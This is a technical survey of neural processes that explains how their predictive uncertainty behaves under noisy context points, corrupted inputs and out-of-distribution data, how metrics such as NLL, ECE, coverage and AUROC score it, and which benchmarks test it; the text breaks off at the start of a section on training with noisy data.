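# How reliable neural process uncertainty is on noisy inputs and out-of-distribution data

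## Neural processes and the ways their inputs can go wrong

A neural process is a neural network that takes a set of observed examples and returns, for any new input, a probability distribution over the output. A group at DeepMind introduced the idea in 2018, and Jha, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *The Neural Process Family*, counted more than fifty papers on it. Researchers have used neural processes to fill in weather fields between stations, map air pollution from scattered sensors and classify images. Much of their appeal in these applications is the stated uncertainty, which helps users judge when to distrust a prediction. That uncertainty is useful only if it stays accurate when a sensor is faulty or an input resembles nothing in the training data, and the basic design does not guarantee this.

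### Four thermometers on a road

Suppose thermometers at kilometres 1, 2, 4 and 7 of a ten-kilometre road read 14, 15, 17 and 13 °C, and we want the temperature at kilometre 5. The four pairs of position and reading form the context set, and kilometre 5 is the target. A neural process might return a mean of 16 °C with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard deviation should be smaller at kilometre 4.1 and much larger at kilometre 9.5.

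The simplest version is the conditional neural process of Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*. It works in three steps. An encoder network $h$ turns each context pair into a vector of numbers, a code. The model averages the codes. A decoder network $g$ then takes the average together with the target position $x_*$ and returns a mean and a variance:

$$r_i = h(x_i, y_i), \qquad r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i, \qquad (\mu_*, \sigma_*^2) = g(x_*, r).$$

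The prediction is the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(\mu_*, \sigma_*^2)$. Because the model averages over the thermometers, their order doesn't matter and their number can vary. The amount of computation grows only with $n + m$, for $n$ context pairs and $m$ targets.

With several targets, the conditional neural process multiplies the separate predictions together. *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (2026) defines the joint prediction as $p(y_T \mid x_T, C) = \prod_{t} \mathcal{N}(y_t; \mu_t, \sigma_t^2)$, where $C$ is the context set and $T$ the set of targets. If kilometre 8 turns out warmer than predicted, kilometre 8.1 almost certainly is too, but a product of independent distributions cannot represent this dependence.

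Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Processes*, dealt with this by adding a latent variable $z$, a random vector that stands for the whole temperature profile. The context now determines a distribution $q(z \mid C)$. The model draws one $z$ from it and uses that same draw at every target, so each draw yields one coherent curve. The full prediction averages over draws:

$$p(y_T \mid x_T, C) = \int \prod_{t \in T} \mathcal{N}\big(y_t;\, \mu(x_t, z),\, \sigma^2(x_t, z)\big)\, q(z \mid C)\, dz.$$

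The curves should spread out with one thermometer and nearly coincide with fifty. *NPBoost* (2026) points out that the average of the draws need not be a normal distribution, even though each draw gives one. For example, two plausible weather patterns can produce two peaks in the average.

A trained network can in principle ignore $z$ altogether. Lara Rangel and Guillas (2026), in *Neural Operator Processes for Probabilistic Operator Learning under Partial Observations*, checked for this in a related architecture by setting $z$ to zero at test time. On smooth random curves the relative error rose from 0.264 to 0.543, so the latent variable was clearly carrying information. (It did not buy accuracy, however: the same architecture without a latent variable had an error of 0.248.)

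Both versions compress the context into one summary, which loses detail. Kim, Mnih and colleagues (2019), in *Attentive Neural Processes*, showed that neural processes often fail to fit the points they condition on and inflate the variance there to compensate. Making the summary longer helped only up to a limit. They attribute the poor fit to averaging, which gives every context point the same weight regardless of the target. *Exploring Convolutional Neural Processes for Weather Downscaling* (2026) describes the same bottleneck for functions with rich spatial structure.

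The attentive neural process replaces the average by a sum whose weights depend on the target:

$$r_* = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(x_*)\, r_i, \qquad a_i(x_*) = \frac{\exp s(x_*, x_i)}{\sum_{j} \exp s(x_*, x_j)}.$$

Here $s$ is a similarity score, for example the negative distance between two positions or the dot product of two learned codes. For kilometre 5, the thermometer at kilometre 4 would typically get the largest weight. Equal weights give the plain average. Kim and colleagues kept the latent variable alongside the weighted sum and found that the model reproduced its context far better, though the computation grows with $n(n+m)$. The weights sum to one wherever the target is, even at kilometre 500, which matters a lot for unfamiliar inputs.

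### The Gaussian process they imitate

Neural processes are an attempt to get the behaviour of a Gaussian process out of a neural network. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its user specifies it through a kernel $k(x, x')$, which gives the covariance of the outputs at two inputs and usually shrinks as the inputs move apart. Take a prior mean of zero and readings $y$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The textbook prediction at $x_*$ then has

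$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \text{variance} = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*,$$

where $K$ holds the covariances among the context inputs and $k_*$ those between the target and each context input. Far from all the data, every entry of $k_*$ goes to zero. The mean falls back to the prior mean, and the variance climbs to $k(x_*, x_*)$, its value before any reading came in. Venkataramanan and Denzler (2025), in *Distance-informed Neural Processes*, present this return to the prior as the remedy for the overconfidence of ordinary networks on unfamiliar data. It depends on the prior being wide. A Gaussian process with a narrow prior would go back to a confident answer, and possibly a wrong one.

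The drawback is that the computation needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of examples, so ten times as many examples take about a thousand times as much work. Somebody also has to choose the kernel, and nobody knows how to write down a good one for data like photographs of faces.

A neural process learns the equivalent of a kernel from data, which can make it much more accurate than a Gaussian process when observations are few. When Garnelo and colleagues had their conditional model fill in face images from 10 random pixels, its mean squared error was 0.039, against 0.247 for a Gaussian process. With 1,000 pixels, the Gaussian process did better, with an error of 0.001 against 0.009, which is consistent with the neural process losing information when it summarizes its inputs. Neural processes also lack the guarantee that predictions will widen far from the data. None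 of their formulas contains a term that must go to zero there, so any return to a wide prediction has to come from training.

### Training over many tasks

A Gaussian process usually fits one function. A neural process trains on many functions, each of which counts as a task: one road on one day, say. At every step the training procedure picks some tasks, takes a random subset of each task's points as context, and adjusts the network parameters $\theta$ to raise the log-likelihood of the target outputs, that is, to minimise

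$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{C,T}\big[\log p_\theta(y_T \mid x_T, C)\big],$$

where $f$ is the task's function. With a latent variable the integral is intractable, and training maximises an approximate lower bound instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid C, T)}\Big[\sum_{t \in T} \log p(y_t \mid x_t, z)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid C, T)\,\|\,q(z \mid C)\big).$$

The first term rewards good predictions when $z$ is drawn from a distribution based on both the context and the target outputs. The KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, penalises large differences between this distribution and the one based on the context alone. The model has to use the context-only distribution at test time because the target outputs are unavailable.

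The network also learns its uncertainty from this training. Targets in a wide gap between context points are hard to predict, and a small variance there gives a poor log-likelihood, so the network learns to widen its predictions in gaps. It learns this only for the situations that occur in training. Kim and colleagues, for example, drew between 3 and 100 context points per curve and took every input from the interval $[-2, 2]$. Their attentive model learned to be less certain away from its context points, but no training signal had acted on its variance at an input outside that interval, such as 5.

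For classification, the decoder returns a probability for each class, and Garnelo and colleagues average the context codes within each class before joining them. In their few-shot test, the model received one labelled example of each of five handwritten characters and then classified a new drawing, with 95.3% accuracy. Those labelled examples served as the context, but an ordinary image classifier receives a photograph at test time without any labelled examples. The usual solution is a context memory, a store of training examples that serves as the context set for every test input.

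The designer has to choose which examples go into the memory. Jung, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Beyond Unimodal* (2023) that a few random training examples may represent the training distribution badly, and that a first-in-first-out store does only slightly better because it doesn't use the model's predictions. Their memory reserves equal space for each class. During training, it repeatedly drops the example with the lowest average attention weight and adds one that is hard for the model to classify. A context memory also changes where noise can enter. On the road, a bad thermometer corrupts the context. With a memory, the context is always the same stored training data, so a corruption that appears only at test time can only enter through the target.

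### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Data uncertainty in a prediction comes from noise, such as the jitter in a thermometer's readings, and more training examples don't remove it. Model uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right function, shrinks with more evidence. In a latent neural process, the variance that the decoder returns for a given $z$ represents data uncertainty, and the variation between curves from different draws of $z$ represents model uncertainty. Lara Rangel and Guillas compute their intervals this way. A conditional neural process returns a single variance that mixes the two. Because $q(z \mid C)$ is itself the output of a network, the spread of the curves in a latent neural process reflects uncertainty about which function of the kind seen in training is present, but not about whether the encoder and decoder still work on this input.

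### What can go wrong

Papers use "robustness" for at least six different situations, and a model can do well in one and badly in another. The main distinction is between corrupted but recognisable inputs, for which a prediction is still useful but should carry more uncertainty, and foreign inputs, which the model should reject.

**Noise on the context outputs.** The thermometer at kilometre 4 reads 27 °C instead of 17 °C. A reliable model should widen its prediction rather than bend its curve through that reading, and its sampled curves should spread apart because the doubt concerns the whole profile. *Robust Neural Processes for Noisy Data* (Shapira and Rosenbaum, 2024) reports nearly the opposite for attentive models trained on clean data. Noisy context points pulled the predicted curve far off course around them, while the sampled curves stayed close together and the pointwise standard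 deviation stayed small. Attention's advantage on clean data is that it lets the model follow individual context points, and this same ability causes the errors when those points are noisy.

**Noise on the target's own input.** Perhaps the readings are fine and the position is wrong. *DnNP* (2026), which proposes a neural process that first denoises its inputs, derives what the predictive variance should then be. Write $X$ for the true position, $x$ for the recorded one, $f$ for the true function and $\sigma_y^2$ for the ordinary output noise:

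$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x, z) = \sigma_y^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(f(X, z) \mid x\big).$$

If the temperature falls by 2 °C per kilometre and the true position is uncertain by a standard deviation of 0.5 km, the second term is $(2 \times 0.5)^2 = 1$. With thermometer noise of 0.5 °C, the variance should then be 1.25 instead of 0.25. Where the temperature is constant, the same position error should add nothing, so increasing the uncertainty everywhere would also be wrong. *DnNP* proves that a model with a fixed output variance cannot match the correct distribution when the second term is positive. That proof does not cover a conditional neural process, which predicts a separate variance for each target and could learn the extra variance if its training positions had the same errors. In classification, a comparable case is a blurred photograph of a cat. "Cat" should usually remain the top answer,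 but its probability should drop as much as accuracy on such photographs does.

**Noise on one modality.** Jung and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis based on an X-ray, a radiologist's text report and the patient's medical history. If the X-ray is ruined, the diagnosis should rely on the other two, and the confidence should fall to roughly what those two would justify alone. In their experiments, a standard neural process given all the features joined into one input had limited robustness to noisy samples.

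**A target outside the training range.** Suppose all training roads end at kilometre 10, and the model must predict the temperature at kilometre 15. Training covers wide gaps inside the range, but not this case. A Gaussian process with a sensible kernel would return to its prior here. A neural process should do the same or flag the target as out of range, but training has not constrained its decoder there. Convolutional neural processes are partly protected because they are translation equivariant, meaning that if the context and target shift by the same distance, the prediction shifts with them. They can therefore handle a road from kilometre 100 to 110, provided that temperature follows the same rules there. If a mountain begins at kilometre 12, those rules change, and the model may make a wrong prediction with high confidence.

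The context can also come from a new family of functions, where every position and reading can look normal and only the pattern is new, such as abrupt jumps where all the training curves were smooth. Garnelo and colleagues showed that a conditional neural process can handle curves that change character partway along, but they had trained it on such curves. Without that training, a reliable model should widen its predictions once the context points don't fit the smooth pattern. Two thermometers may give too little data for any method to detect the mismatch, but with fifty, predicting each reading from the other forty-nine would expose it quickly.

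**An image of an unknown class.** A digit classifier that receives a letter must still divide its probability among the ten digits, all of which are wrong, so the only good outcome is to reject the input. Garnelo and colleagues state in a figure caption that uncertainty grows when a new example comes from an unobserved class, but the results they report are accuracies on known classes. Jung and colleagues tested a foreign point in a small two-class problem. Dot-product attention still placed heavy weight on the stored examples, even though they were far away, and the classifier gave a confident answer. They propose distance-based attention as a fix. Lower confidence alone wouldn't fully solve the problem. A smudged digit that could be a 3 or an 8 may get 50% for each, and so may a letter B. The classifier should give its best guess for the smudged digit, with accurate probabilities, but refer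 the B to a person. Telling them apart requires some measure of how far the input lies from the training data.

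## How reliability is scored under noise and on unfamiliar data

No single score can measure both whether a digit classifier gives accurate probabilities for a smudged digit and whether it would reject a letter B. *Evidential Turing Processes* (Kandemir, Haussmann and colleagues, 2021) uses log-likelihood to measure overall fit, expected calibration error (ECE) to check the probabilities where classes overlap, and AUROC to measure how well the model spots inputs from another source. For regression, interval coverage takes the place of ECE, and many image papers add predictive entropy and AUPR. A model whose uncertainty is useless can still do well on any of these scores, so it matters what each one fails to measure.

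### Log-likelihood

For a normal prediction with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-likelihood of an outcome $y$ is

$$\log \mathcal{N}(y;\mu,\sigma^2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A small $\sigma$ raises the left-hand term but increases the penalty for every error. At kilometre 5, the forecast of 16 °C with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C scores −0.82 if the true temperature is 16.4 °C and −13.2 if it is 20 °C. With a standard deviation of 2 °C, the same forecast would score −1.63 and −3.61, which is slightly worse for the small error but much better for the large one. On average over many targets, the score is highest when the stated distribution is the true one, and statisticians call a score with this property proper. For a classifier, the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. Many papers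 report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), for which lower is better.

With a latent variable, the score needs an average over $K$ draws of $z$. Write $d_k(t)$ for the density that the $k$-th draw gives to the true outcome at target $t$. With $m$ targets, there are two ways to take the average:

$$\text{pointwise: } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log\left(\frac{d_1(t) + \dots + d_K(t)}{K}\right), \qquad \text{joint: } \log\left(\frac{\prod_t d_1(t) + \dots + \prod_t d_K(t)}{K}\right).$$

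*DnNP* uses the pointwise version (with a minus sign), which doesn't measure whether a model's curves are coherent. Suppose one model's curves are either 10 °C at both kilometre 8 and kilometre 8.1 or 20 °C at both, while another model's curves always change from 10 to 20 °C or from 20 to 10 °C between the two positions. Both models give the same prediction at each position taken alone, so they get the same pointwise score. If the truth is 10 °C at both, the first model gets a much better joint score. Using a small number of draws, $K$, also tends to underestimate the log-likelihood. Shapira and Rosenbaum use 50 per function.

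Log-likelihoods also depend on units. Converting the road's temperatures to Fahrenheit lowers every score by $\log 1.8 \approx 0.59$, even though the forecasts are equivalent. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same data with the same scaling.

A more serious problem is that easy targets can dominate the NLL and hide failures on hard ones. *DnNP* tests models on completing handwritten digits from 100 observed pixels whose recorded positions contain errors. With a position error of 0.005 (on an image 2 units wide), its denoising model had an NLL of −0.0630, and 72.6% of the completed digits were classified correctly. With an error of 0.2, accuracy fell to 18.4%, but the NLL was very slightly better, at −0.0637. According to the paper, the NLL mostly reflects how well the model predicts pixel intensities, which changes little as the position errors grow.

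It also matters whether the targets themselves are noisy. Say that two models have both learned the temperature curve exactly, and that thermometer noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. One model states a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other 0.1:

| Stated standard deviation | Score on the true curve | Average score on noisy readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.73 |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | −11.1 |

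Shapira and Rosenbaum evaluate all their models on clean targets, which suits someone who wants to recover the underlying function. Someone who wants to predict the next thermometer reading needs scores on noisy targets, where a method that ranks first on clean targets by shrinking its variance could rank lower.

### Calibration error for classifiers

To compute ECE, sort the test predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the top class. In each bin $B_b$, compare the average confidence with the fraction of correct predictions, then average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

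$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_b) - \mathrm{conf}(B_b)\big|.$$

Jung and colleagues use 15 bins, as do Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Accuracy*. For an example with two bins, suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and makes 40 predictions at 65% confidence and gets 70% of them right. Its ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$.

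ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Lehmann and colleagues, who study image encoders for satellite photographs rather than neural processes, also report mean confidence minus mean accuracy. In the example this is $0.83 - 0.76 = +0.07$, so the classifier is overconfident on balance. The sign matters under noise, where overconfidence is usually the more dangerous error.

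The best-known blind spot is that a useless predictor can pass. On ten equally common classes, a classifier that assigns 10% to every class for every image has 10% confidence and 10% accuracy, and its ECE is zero. This happens in milder form with real models. On clean images, a baseline of random, untrained features in the tests by Lehmann and colleagues had an accuracy of 0.739 and an ECE of 0.039. General-purpose encoders had nearly the same ECE, 0.038, with an accuracy of 0.839. Log-likelihood does catch the useless predictor: its NLL is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, and a good classifier's is far lower. So does the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer,

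$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k}\big(p_{i,k} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\big)^2.$$

The useless predictor gets a Brier score of 0.9, and a perfect one gets 0. The score can't exceed 2 for any one prediction, so a few confident mistakes distort it less than they distort the NLL.

Small test sets have the opposite effect, making a calibrated model look poorly calibrated. If a bin holds ten predictions at 80% confidence, chance will typically put its accuracy about 10 points above or below 80%, and ECE counts either gap as an error. One of the datasets in Jung and colleagues' tests has only 680 samples across 68 classes, so small ECE differences on it don't mean much.

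Finally, ECE makes little sense for images of unknown classes. Every answer is wrong there, so the ECE is just the average confidence.

### Interval coverage for regression

A 95% interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time. If $[l_i, u_i]$ is the model's interval for target $i$, its coverage is

$$\mathrm{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,l_i \le y_i \le u_i\,].$$

For a normally distributed prediction, the 95% interval is $\mu \pm 1.96\sigma$. For a latent neural process, one can draw many values of $z$, draw one outcome from the decoder's distribution for each, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the outcomes. The spread of the mean curves alone, which is easy to use by mistake, gives an interval for the underlying function. That interval will contain noisy readings too rarely even if the model is perfect.

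Coverage at 95% gives little information about the rest of the distribution, so it is better to check several levels. Venkataramanan and Denzler do this with a regression "ECE", using Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon's method of comparing predicted and observed frequencies across probability levels. Its values are not comparable with those of the classification score of the same name.

An uninformative model can score well on coverage, as it can on ECE. An interval that spans the middle 95% of all training temperatures will have about 95% coverage on similar roads, even though it uses no thermometer readings. Reporting the average interval width next to the coverage reveals this problem. Coverage also averages over positions. If the intervals contain every reading near the thermometers but only 90% of those in the gaps, and half of the targets lie in gaps, the overall coverage is still 95%. All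 the misses are then in the gaps, where users most need the uncertainty, so coverage should be broken down by distance from the nearest context point.

Estimating coverage also takes a lot of data. With 100 independent targets, the measured coverage of a correct 95% interval has a sampling error of about 2 percentage points. The error is larger when targets come from the same function, because they are not independent and a bad prediction for that function can miss twenty of them at once. A test on many functions with a few targets each is therefore more informative than one on a few functions with many targets each.

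### Predictive entropy

Entropy measures how widely a classifier spreads its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k.$$

Predictive entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes get equal shares. That maximum is 2.30 for ten classes and 4.61 for a hundred. Researchers mostly want entropy to be high on images that belong to none of the classes, where ECE and log-likelihood can't be computed because there is no correct label.

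A classifier that is wrong on 8% of known images should not be certain about all of them, so lower entropy on these images is not always better, although papers often mark it that way. In Venkataramanan and Denzler's CIFAR-10 results, the ordinary classifier had the lowest entropy on known images, 0.122, and an ECE of 0.032. Their own model had a higher entropy, 0.209, and a lower ECE, 0.011.

Entropy also doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. If every draw of $z$ gives 50% to "3" and 50% to "8", the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69. If half the draws give 100% to "3" and the other half give 100% to "8", the entropy is still 0.69, although the draws now disagree completely.

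### AUROC

A detector gives each input an uncertainty $u$, which may be the entropy, a variance or something else, and flags inputs above some threshold as foreign. AUROC summarises all thresholds at once. It equals the fraction of pairs, each with one in-distribution and one out-of-distribution (OOD) input, in which the OOD input has the higher uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n\,m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\mathbf{1}\big[u^{\text{out}}_j > u^{\text{in}}_i\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\big[u^{\text{out}}_j = u^{\text{in}}_i\big]\Big).$$

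Suppose three in-distribution inputs have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and three OOD inputs have uncertainties of 0.5, 1.2 and 1.5. Pairing each OOD input with each in-distribution input gives nine pairs. The OOD input has the higher uncertainty in every pair except the one with 0.5 and 0.9, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A random detector gets 0.5 on average.

Multiplying all six uncertainties by ten keeps every pair in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.89. If the uncertainties were standard deviations, though, the intervals would be ten times as wide. Any transformation that preserves the order leaves the AUROC unchanged, so AUROC contains no information about calibration. A later section covers the dispute over what detection scores do show.

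AUROC also doesn't show where to put the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.4 flags all three OOD inputs but also one of the three familiar ones, while a threshold of 1.0 flags no familiar inputs but misses one OOD input. Which is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

Two models' AUROCs may also be based on different definitions of uncertainty. Jung and colleagues follow each method's own convention, so they use the variance across members for an ensemble, entropy for the evidential Turing process, and a formula based on the total size of the class scores for another baseline. This is a fair way to compare complete methods, but it doesn't show how much of a difference in AUROC comes from the network and how much from the formula.

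### AUPR and the base rate

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common each kind of input is. One of the two sets has to be the "positive" class. Precision is the fraction of flagged inputs that are positive, and recall is the fraction of positive inputs that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall, usually at the expense of precision. With $P_k$ and $R_k$ as the precision and recall after the $k$ highest-ranked inputs,

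$$\mathrm{AUPR} \approx \sum_{k}(R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k.$$

In the six-input example with OOD as positive, the precision is 1, 1 and 3/4 as the detector reaches each OOD input, and the AUPR is their average, 0.92. If there were ten copies of each in-distribution input, the last precision would drop to 3/13 and the AUPR to 0.74, but the AUROC would still be 0.89. The AUPR's sensitivity to the proportion of OOD inputs is useful when the test set has a realistic mix. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that flags 95% of OOD inputs and 5% of in-distribution ones will raise more than fifty false alarms for every OOD input it detects, and its AUROC can still be high.

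Benchmark mixes are rarely realistic, though, and then the base rate mostly causes confusion. A random detector's precision is the share of positives at every threshold, so its AUPR is about equal to that share. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images and that of SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, has 26,032. With SVHN as the positive class, a random detector scores

$$\frac{26{,}032}{10{,}000 + 26{,}032} \approx 0.72,$$

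and with CIFAR-10 as the positive class it scores 0.28. For CIFAR-10 against the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, it scores 0.5 either way.

Venkataramanan and Denzler report an AUPR of 76.34% for the ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but don't state which set is positive. Assuming they used both full test sets, this classifier was barely better than random if SVHN was positive, but a fairly good detector if CIFAR-10 was. Comparisons between models on the same pair of datasets are still valid, but AUPRs of 97% on SVHN and 91% on CIFAR-100 don't show which set is harder.

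### What the benchmarks change

The usual benchmarks test quite different kinds of failure, and some of them leave calibration under noise unmeasured.

| Benchmark | What changes | Usual scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functions drawn from Gaussian processes | Noise on the context outputs | Log-likelihood; regression calibration error |
| CelebA face images | Noise on the colours of the observed pixels | Log-likelihood |
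| Six multimodal datasets | Noise on half of the modalities | Accuracy, averaged over ten noise levels |
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption of the test image, with the label unchanged | Accuracy, NLL and ECE at each severity |
| CIFAR against SVHN or TinyImageNet | Images from another source, mostly of unknown classes | AUROC or AUPR; entropy |
| Predator-prey populations | Real records in place of simulations | Log-likelihood |

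Functions drawn from Gaussian processes are easy to generate, and their true values are known. Venkataramanan and Denzler draw inputs from $[-2, 2]$, give the model 3 to 50 context points, and test on 2,000 functions. Their noise test uses 5, 10 or 15% noise. Shapira and Rosenbaum instead add noise of standard deviation $s$ to a randomly chosen fraction $s$ of the points, where $s$ is the noise level, and leave the others clean. The average noise variance over all points is then $s^3$, or 0.027 at level 0.3 and 0.216 at level 0.6. Doubling the level multiplies the variance by eight, so if a model seems to hold up at first and then collapses, this may only reflect how quickly the variance grows.

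They also vary which training data is noisy. In one set-up, the models train on clean data and noise is added only at test time. In another, the training contexts are noisy but the targets are clean, so the model can learn to filter noise out. In the third, all the data is noisy. Results from these set-ups can't be pooled, because only the models trained on clean data are tested on noise that was absent from their training. *DnNP*'s experiments with noisy positions have a similar limit, because they train a separate model for each noise level and test it only at that level.

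In CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, each image is a function from pixel position to colour. The model receives a few hundred noisy pixels and predicts the rest. No one can write down the true distribution of faces, which makes this a harder and more realistic test than smooth random curves but leaves no ideal prediction to compare against.

Jung and colleagues use six multimodal datasets, each with two to six modalities. Only one, a set of bird photographs and descriptions, combines images with text. In the others, every modality comes from images, for example as different sets of extracted features. The noise is added to the features rather than the original pictures, so it resembles a failing sensor less closely than noise in the pictures would. They report accuracy on the noisy samples but ECE only on the clean ones, so a model could score well and still be badly overconfident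 when a modality fails.

Out-of-distribution images are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs of animals and vehicles. SVHN's house numbers look very different, and simple differences in colour and texture may be enough to tell the two sets apart. CIFAR-100 is a harder test because it has similar photographs of other classes. TinyImageNet, a reduced version of a large photograph collection, includes cats, dogs and sports cars, which overlap with CIFAR-10's classes. If a CIFAR-10 classifier confidently labels one of those cats "cat", the label is correct, but the benchmark counts it as a failed detection.

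In the predator-prey test, Venkataramanan and Denzler train the model on populations simulated from the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard description of how predator and prey populations rise and fall together. They then test it on real Hudson's Bay records of hares and lynx. These records differ from the simulations because of measurement error, weather, trapping and disease, so we can't tell from a low score which of these caused it. Ten runs show how much results vary with training and the choice of context points, but the test uses only one pair of historical series, so it doesn't show how results would vary across other animal populations.

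The layout of the context points can differ between training and testing even without noise or new classes. Lara Rangel and Guillas train models on physical fields with context points that are spread uniformly, clustered, or a mixture of both, and test each model on all three layouts. Comparing the results makes it possible to tell whether a model does poorly because the layout is hard for every model or because it differs from the training layout. Mismatches affected the quality of the uncertainty as well as the mean prediction.

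### How CIFAR-10-C is built

Hendrycks and Dietterich published CIFAR-10-C in 2019. They applied computer-generated corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, each at five severities, to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and kept the original labels. Jung and colleagues count 15 corruption types, while *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) counts 19 because it includes four extra types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning. The 15 main types give $15 \times 5 \times 10{,}000 = 750{,}000$ corrupted test images.

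Severity is the strength setting of a corruption. Lehmann and colleagues built a similar test for satellite images, in which motion blur averages over 3, 5, 9, 15 or 21 neighbouring pixels at severities 1 to 5. Different corruptions can be unequally harmful at the same severity. In their tests, mean accuracy at severity 3 was 0.66 under motion blur but only 0.15 under sensor noise. An average over corruption types therefore mixes images that are still easy with nearly unreadable ones, and two models with the same average may fail on different images.

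The standard protocol is to train on clean CIFAR-10 and evaluate on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C without retraining, as *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* does. Jung and colleagues instead use the corrupted images as the known data, which the model must distinguish from SVHN and CIFAR-100. They treat three corruption types, at severities 1, 3 and 5, as three modalities of one input. A result "on CIFAR-10-C" can thus refer to calibration under unseen corruption or to how well a model whose known data is corrupted detects images from other datasets.

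### A test procedure for one model

The following procedure checks a single trained neural process for the failures above. It requires only more complete reporting on existing benchmarks.

1. Freeze the model and measure a clean baseline. This includes the context memory, the number of draws of $z$ and any calibration settings, all of which should come from validation data without the test corruptions. Record accuracy or squared error, log-likelihood, and ECE or coverage with interval width. Add a predictor that ignores its input, so that readers can see what a useless model would score. The clean baseline also exposes bad trades: when Lehmann and colleagues replaced the final layer with a Gaussian process, ECE under severe cloud roughly halved but ECE on clean images tripled.

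2. Add noise at one place at a time. For regression, the places are the context outputs, the context positions and the target positions. For a multimodal model, corrupt each modality alone and then in combinations. For a classifier with a context memory, corrupt the test image, and run a separate test with corrupted stored examples if the memory could contain them in practice. Use at least five strengths, from barely noticeable up to the point where the model is no better than the useless predictor. Keep the same trained model throughout, and report models that were retrained for each noise level in a separate table.

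3. Measure calibration at every strength, with the sign of the error. A clean score is a poor substitute. Lehmann and colleagues ranked 16 encoders by ECE on clean images and again under moderately heavy cloud, and the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For regression, state whether the targets are clean or noisy, and preferably report both. Break coverage down by distance from the context, since noise on a single thermometer should mostly affect predictions near it.

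4. Change the task without adding noise. Move the targets outside the training range, cluster the context points, and draw functions from a family that was absent in training. Check whether the intervals widen enough to keep their coverage, because wider intervals alone don't show that the model has compensated for the change.

5. Test detection on a near and a far OOD set. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 and SVHN would do. Use equal numbers of familiar and foreign images, name the positive class, and give both AUROC and AUPR with their chance levels. Then repeat the test with corrupted CIFAR-10 images as the familiar set. If AUROC falls sharply, the detector is partly responding to image quality and would reject many blurred cats that the classifier can still recognise.

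6. Repeat everything with several training seeds, and draw new contexts and new noise each time. Give every model the same contexts and noise within a repeat, so that the comparison is not between an easy draw and a hard one. Shapira and Rosenbaum ran their random-curve tests three or four times but their CelebA test only once per configuration, because of its computing cost. Venkataramanan and Denzler used ten runs, and calibration was still noisy: on smooth random curves, their model's ECE was 0.093 ± 0.054 and a standard neural process's was 0.102 ± 0.082. With a spread that large, a single run could easily have put the two in the opposite order.

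## The case for training on the noise a model will meet

A neural process learns from its training tasks how closely to follow the readings in its context set. If those readings were always exact, training rewarded curves that passed through them and never penalised a curve for following a wrong reading, such as one from a faulty thermometer. On this view, the training tasks should include the noise the model will meet in use, so that its predictions from noisy data are reliable.

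Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, give the mathematics behind this argument for prior-fitted networks, close relatives of neural processes that learn from very large numbers of artificial datasets. The expected training loss is smallest when the network's prediction equals the posterior predictive distribution

$$p(y_* \mid x_*, C) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, f)\, p(f \mid C)\, df,$$

which is the answer that Bayes' rule gives when the training tasks serve as the prior. The same reasoning applies to a conditional neural process, as far as a normal distribution can match that answer, and roughly to the latent version, which trains on a bound.

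A small Gaussian process example shows how much the training tasks matter. The prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and there is a single reading $y$ at the target's position. If readings are exact, the right prediction for the true curve is $y$ with a variance of 0. If readings have a noise variance of 0.25, the right prediction is $0.8y$ with a variance of 0.2. A perfectly trained network would give the first prediction after clean training and the second after noisy training. On noisy readings, the zero-variance prediction is badly overconfident.

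### Clean, half-clean and noisy training

Shapira and Rosenbaum tested this in 2024 by varying which parts of the training data were noisy. As before, their noise level sets both the standard deviation of the errors and the share of points with errors. The outputs are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1.

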